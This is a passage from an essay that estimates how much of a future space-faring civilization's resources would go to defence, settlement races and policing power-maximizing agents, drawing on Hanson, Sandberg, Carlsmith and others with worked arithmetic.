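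A civilization that gave up large black holes could lose far more. Fusion turns about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy. Sandberg points out that matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release almost 40% of its mass as energy. A civilization that avoided black holes altogether for fear of attack could therefore lose more than 98% of the energy it might have had. The largest black hole in a galaxy sits at its centre, where any enemy can find it. Millidge's compromise is to use the central black hole anyway, beam the power out to mobile habitats, and accept that an attack might destroy the power station.

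The same compromise makes sense for many other targets. Suppose a fixed power station produces 10% more than a scattered system, has a one in 100,000 chance of being hit each year, and would take 100 years of its output to replace. The expected loss is 0.1% of its output a year, much less than the 10% gain, so it is better to build the station. A civilization would need to scatter only what it couldn't recover from losing, such as its minds and the means to rebuild.

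Minds are the hardest things to scatter, because their parts have to communicate. A signal crosses a computer the size of Jupiter in about half a second. If the computer were spread over one AU, the signal would take more than eight minutes, about 1,000 times as long. A civilization that valued a few enormous, fast minds would therefore lose much more by scattering than one made up of many small minds, each of which would fit inside one habitat.

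Wiblin concludes that probably few of the universe's resources will be wasted in the long run, because mature civilizations are so hard to dislodge. This follows for the resources used in fighting, but less clearly for those used to make a civilization hard to dislodge. If scattering reduced a civilization's useful output by 10%, and lasers and sensors took another 0.1%, its defence share would be about 10%, and counting only weapons would miss almost all of it.

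Hiding also makes disarmament treaties hard to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a rival has disarmed only if they know where its factories are, but Millidge's defender moves its factories unpredictably and hides its reserves. A civilization may therefore have to give up some protection against attack to let others verify that it has disarmed.

### Guarding borders and guarding sites

Large civilizations might have an advantage over small ones, because borders grow more slowly than what lies inside them. Take a spherical civilization of radius R, and suppose that guarding each square light year of its border costs b a year, while each cubic light year inside produces y. The share of output that goes into guarding the border is

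4πR²b / (4πR³y/3) = 3b/(yR)

so a civilization with ten times the radius spends a tenth of the share. If it spends 3% at a radius of 10 light years, it will spend 0.3% at 100 light years.

The Milky Way's shape limits this saving. Korhonen treats it as a disc 100,000 light years wide and 1,000 thick. A civilization can expand as a sphere only until its radius reaches 500 light years, when the share is 0.06%. After that, it has to spread sideways. If it also has to guard the top and bottom of the disc against other galaxies, its border grows almost as fast as its volume, and the share falls only to about 0.02% by the time it fills the galaxy.

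Border defence also works better if forces in one place can help those in another. With 25,000 years' warning of an attack from Andromeda, reserves travelling at 99% of the speed of light could gather from about 25,000 light years away. With 15 days' warning of an attack from the nearest star, they could come from only about 15 light days away. Help couldn't arrive from another star in time, so neighbouring systems would each have to keep enough forces to survive alone.

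Some attacks can bypass border defences. Outposts at the edge of a galaxy can't stop a laser beam aimed at the middle, and a self-replicating probe that slips past them could start building anywhere. If every site needs its own protection, the share of output spent on local defences stays the same as a civilization grows. A civilization that spent 0.5% of each site's output on them would spend at least 0.5% overall.

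Each site needs far more defence if it has to withstand a large enemy's entire force. Suppose two equal powers each have 1,000 sites, and the attacker puts 5% of its total output into a force that it can send against any one of them. If each unit spent on defence can hold off a thousand spent on attack, the defender must also spend 5% of its output to hold every site. With a millionfold advantage, it needs only 0.005%. But if each power had 100 billion sites, even a defender with a millionfold advantage would have to spend 5,000 times its entire output. Very large civilizations therefore couldn't make every site impregnable. They could at most ensure that capturing a site took more resources than it was worth, which would keep them safe from rivals that cared about the loss.

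## Rivals that will not bargain and races for unclaimed resources

Making conquest unprofitable deters only rivals that care about their losses, and treaties and mergers work only with rivals that prefer a deal to a fight. Agents that want power for its own sake might not want a deal, and a civilization can't make a treaty with neighbours it hasn't met. Even rivals that never fight could use up a lot of resources in a rush to claim empty stars.

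### Waste that nobody wants and waste that somebody wants

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, rivals do something wasteful that they would all prefer to avoid, such as engaging in an ordinary arms race. Agents that can make binding agreements could solve this problem, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they often will.

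The second problem is a rival that wants what everyone else regards as waste. An agent that likes having weapons, for instance, has no reason to sign an arms treaty. Carlsmith's main example is a power maximizer, which values growth and control of resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts", but later in the talk he regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests.

On Fearon's account, bargaining fails only if the rival gains more from the fighting or burning than the other side loses. In the earlier example of a prize worth 10 and even odds, an ordinary side would give up as much as 6 to avoid a war. If its rival is a power maximizer that values the fight itself at 2, fighting is worth 5 + 2 = 7 to the rival. That is more than the 6 on offer, so no split can satisfy both sides. But a power maximizer that only wants as many resources as possible also loses something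 in a war, so it would accept 5 or 6.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption is that an agent can copy any competitive strategy used by agents with other goals. One agent may want paper clips and another may want happy people, but both first need energy, factories and safe borders. If this is right, an agent's goals would affect what it did with its winnings but not how well it competed.

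Burning resources for speed may break this assumption. Suppose burning one galaxy makes all of a civilization's remaining probes 1% faster, and expansion has to stop at a fixed date. Expanding 1% faster covers about 3% more space. If 1,000 galaxies are still within reach, the extra speed gains the civilization about 30, so almost any civilization would burn the one. If only ten are within reach, it would lose one galaxy to gain 0.3 of one. The paper-clip maker would stop burning galaxies at that point, but a power maximizer that cared only about expanding would keep going and get ahead.

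In this example, the power maximizer gets an advantage only near the end of the race, when there is little left to win. A patient civilization could match it until then, because instructions for what to do after the race take up almost no room on a probe. If these instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. But a civilization that keeps up by burning galaxies wastes as much as its rival does.

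Carlsmith lists other things that can put an agent with good values at a disadvantage. The agent might refuse to lie or make threats, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think while a less cautious rival launches its probes.

### How one rival could make everyone arm

While there are empty stars, settling them probably takes a power maximizer fewer resources than any other way of growing. When they run out, it can grow only by taking what others own, so it builds weapons whenever it expects them to capture more resources than they use up. Its neighbours then have to build enough defences that each conquest would use up more resources than it gained. Civilizations further away may not be able to tell these defences from preparations for an attack, and may arm too.

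How much this costs depends on how cheap defence is. Suppose a power maximizer owns 1% as much as everyone else combined and turns all of it into weapons. It can strike any of 1,000 sites, and help can't reach a site in time. If each unit of defence stops a units of attack, the others have to spend

1% × 1,000/a

of their resources to hold every site. This is 10% if a is 100, 1% if a is 1,000 and 0.001% if a is a million. So a single rival with a hundredth of the resources could push everyone else's spending to four times today's world military burden, or hardly affect it. Carlsmith says people often assure him that they are confident defence will have the advantage in space, but he doesn't take this for granted.

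Power maximizers that kept attacking at a loss would shrink and lose out to competitors, so those that lasted for millions of years would mostly be the ones that attacked only when they expected a net gain. Defenders would deter these attackers if defence took few resources, but might not if it took moderately more. For example, a patient attacker might value a site at 100,000 years of its output. Even if overcoming defences took a thousand times the resources needed to build them, deterring this attacker would require defences worth 100 years of the site's output. If 5% of those defences wore out each year, replacing them would take five times what the site produced.

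### Burning the cosmic commons

A race for empty stars could produce agents like this even if nobody designed them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that can start new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so the first seed to land keeps the star.

Suppose a colony has resources R, each seed costs C, and A seeds have to leave for one to survive the journey. The colony can launch R/C seeds, and the number of new colonies it founds on average is

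G = R/(CA)

If G is above 1, colonies at the frontier are multiplying. Some could launch fewer seeds a little earlier, or send them a little further, and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when each frontier colony spends everything on seeds and leaves only one successor on average, even if it launches a million seeds.

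The frontier ends up belonging to settlers that spend nearly everything on further settlement, even if nobody wants this, because colonies that stop to enjoy what they have fall behind. This requires that settlers' values vary, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that settlement continues for many generations. Hanson (2008) adds in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

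In the 1998 paper, Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He didn't estimate what share of resources would burn, though the paper's title suggests nearly everything would. He uses the model to explain how settlers could have passed through our region long ago and left so much starlight unused. If settlers burned every planet and asteroid in a system like ours but left the star, they would destroy about 0.2% of the system's mass. If they also wasted all the starlight for 100,000 years, they would lose about 0.002% of what the Sun will give off over the next five billion years. The loss could be far larger if they found a way to turn a star's mass into energy quickly.

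The number of generations also matters. If each wave of settlement claims ten times as much as the wave before, and every wave except the last burns all it has, about 10% of the total is lost. The loss rises to about 50% if each wave claims only twice as much as the one before. Settlers who crossed the Milky Way in hops of ten light years would need 10,000 generations, which would give competition plenty of time to shape their values. A civilization that sent probes directly from home to every star would need only one generation.

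### How much energy a race needs

Launching probes directly to other galaxies looks feasible. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for this needs only the material and energy of one solar system, and the probes would copy themselves on arrival to settle the stars there. The plan wasn't designed for speed, so Sandberg (2018) worked out in *Space races* what a faster expansion would take.

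The energy needed to accelerate a mass m to speed v is

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit. A probe that has to brake on arrival also needs fuel, which adds to the mass it starts with. The table assumes a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, and a payload of 500 tonnes, the largest that Sandberg mentions.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Starting mass per tonne of payload | Time the Sun takes to give off the launch energy | Delay behind light over 100,000 light years |
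|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 tonnes | 0.00003 seconds | 100,000 years |
| 90% | 4.4 tonnes | 0.0007 seconds | 11,000 years |
| 99% | 14 tonnes | 0.01 seconds | 1,000 years |
| 99.9% | 45 tonnes | 0.1 seconds | 100 years |
| 99.99% | 141 tonnes | 1.2 seconds | 10 years |

Near light speed, cutting the delay to a tenth takes about ten times as much energy, but the energy needed is still tiny for a civilization that has a whole star. Sending such a probe to each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars at 99% of the speed of light would take about 32 years of the Sun's output. At 99.99%, it would take about 3,700 years of the Sun's output, a negligible part of what the galaxy's stars will produce.

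There is also a limit to how fast probes can go, because at high speed the thin gas between the stars hits them like a particle beam and heats them. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could travel at about 99.995%. Dust may limit small probes to lower speeds.

Once rivals reach the speed limit, they can improve their chances only by sending more probes, which could be much more wasteful. If two civilizations each own half a galaxy and compete for an empty one, and each side's expected share of it is proportional to what it spends, then in equilibrium each spends half of what it owns. Together they use up a quarter of the resources in both galaxies. It's unclear whether sending more probes would keep raising the odds like this, since one successful landing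 is enough to claim a star.

The group that leaves first doesn't always win the race, either. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A weaker group would need about 360 years if it left at once, but only 214 if it first collected resources from nearby stars. On a trip of a billion light years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a probe faster by one part in a billion. Rivals may therefore do better to wait until their technology stops improving. But a richer group that can see what a weaker one is doing can beat it to every target, so the weaker one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

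Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources. He is more worried about what happens afterwards, when the settlers are too far apart to enforce agreements. He and two colleagues argue that a given amount of resources could be up to 10³⁰ times as valuable in the distant future as they are now. If they are right, a civilization that used its resources early because it feared losing them could waste far more than it would spend on weapons.

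### Why a settlement race is a separate loss

Most spending on a settlement race doesn't count towards the defence share, because a faster probe doesn't deter an attack or guard anything. Measures of human military spending likewise exclude what homesteaders paid for fast horses to reach free land first. Armed escorts and garrisons would count, as would a settlement built only to deny a rival a base for attacks.

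Hanson and Sandberg both leave defence out of their models. In Hanson's model, whoever lands first keeps the star. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe because their owner could destroy them rather than let an invader have them, though he notes that this wouldn't deter an invader with other goals. Any spending on arms would add to the losses in both models. A civilization that spent 0.1% of its resources on defence and 10% on racing would lose 10.1% in total, and its defence share would leave out most of that loss. We can't use human ratios to estimate how much would go to racing.

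### Strangers at the border

Civilizations that begin in different galaxies can't agree on anything before they start to expand. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, a 2022 post in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson considers "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change whatever they reach. He and his colleagues estimate that one appears per million galaxies and that they spread at about half the speed of light. If our descendants also expand, they would meet one in roughly a billion years.

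A young civilization would have no idea how strong its future neighbours would be. It might tax its interior heavily and move the proceeds to the border, in case a neighbour was doing the same. If both did this, their forces would cancel out and the resources would be mostly wasted. Hanson gives five conditions that could together lead to the waste of much or even most of what the civilizations own:

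1. Civilizations plan for the very long term.
2. They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily convert them back to civilian use.
3. Defence has too small an advantage over attack.
4. Governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send resources to the border.
5. They are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering to a much larger force.

Hanson doesn't give probabilities for the five conditions. If each independently had a 50% chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time. If 90% of all resources were lost in that case, the expected loss would be about 2.8%, slightly more than today's world military burden. AI civilizations might meet the fourth condition more easily than human ones, because the binding agreements that keep peace inside a civilization would also help it raise an enormous army.

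But Hanson's own figures suggest that a civilization could wait before arming. He thinks it may take enormous resources to move large forces faster than about 2% of the speed of light. At that speed, forces 20 million light years behind a border would take a billion years to reach it. Observers at the border could see them leave 980 million years before they arrived, leaving plenty of time to respond. Arming against an unknown neighbour makes more sense if forces can move faster or stay hidden.

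Carlsmith doubts there will be any neighbours to meet. The case for them comes mainly from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), by Hanson and colleagues. Most stars will last much longer than the Sun, so we might expect most advanced life to appear much later than humans did. Our early arrival is less surprising if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. However, it needs little explanation if long-lived stars can't support advanced life and its evolution takes very few improbable steps. Carlsmith prefers the simpler explanation that we see no aliens because life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely big.

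Carlsmith could be right even if Hanson's estimate is only moderately wrong. Suppose neighbouring civilizations start 1.5 billion light years apart. Because the universe is expanding, probes travelling at half the speed of light can reach at most about 7.7 billion light years by Sandberg's figures, even if they stop along the way to speed up again. Two civilizations that started more than about 15 billion light years apart would never meet. For neighbours to be that far apart, ten times the assumed distance, civilizations would have to be 1,000 times rarer, which is a small change given how little anyone knows about the origin of life. If the chance of meeting anyone is 20%, the expected loss falls from 2.8% to less than 0.6%.

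### Preventing power maximizers

A civilization can't control what arises in other galaxies, but it might stop power maximizers from arising at home. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such prevention, despite the risk of tyranny. A civilization could ban the creation of these agents, or allow them but limit their growth. Either policy needs inspectors and police, who count towards the share of resources spent on defence.

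Acting early would take far fewer resources than acting late. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone describes a race to surround the Sun with solar collectors that power the construction of more collectors. In his model, a rival that starts four years late has to invest about 80 times as much as the first mover to catch up (for example, $40 billion instead of $500 million), and one that starts five years late has to invest about 150 times as much. Stone considers an open race for the galaxy a failure and wants humanity to focus on preventing anyone from seizing control before interstellar expansion begins.

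Frequent inspections could keep the police force small. Suppose an illegal power maximizer starts with a millionth of a star system's resources and doubles them every three weeks. It would need about 60 weeks to match everyone else in the system. Inspectors who checked every site every six weeks would find it before it had grown more than fourfold, when a police force with 0.01% of the system's resources would still have at least 25 times as much. The inspections would probably take more resources than the force. If they took 0.5%, they would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of spending 40% on defence by more than 1.25 percentage points.

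Inspectors would also have to decide which agents count as power maximizers. An agent that wants resources for some purpose may gradually come to want them for their own sake, and competition may favour agents that do. Judging a learning mind's goals is hard, so the police might restrict rapid growth by anyone. This rule would be easier to enforce, but it would also restrict harmless agents, and its enforcers could use it to suppress rivals.

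A ban on interstellar settlement would be simpler still. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to be tempted by one, because independent colonies could escape its rules on competition and population growth. But a single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban, and a civilization that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one. Even a successful ban, which might bring the civilization's defence share close to zero, would mean giving up all but one of the galaxy's 100 billion stars.
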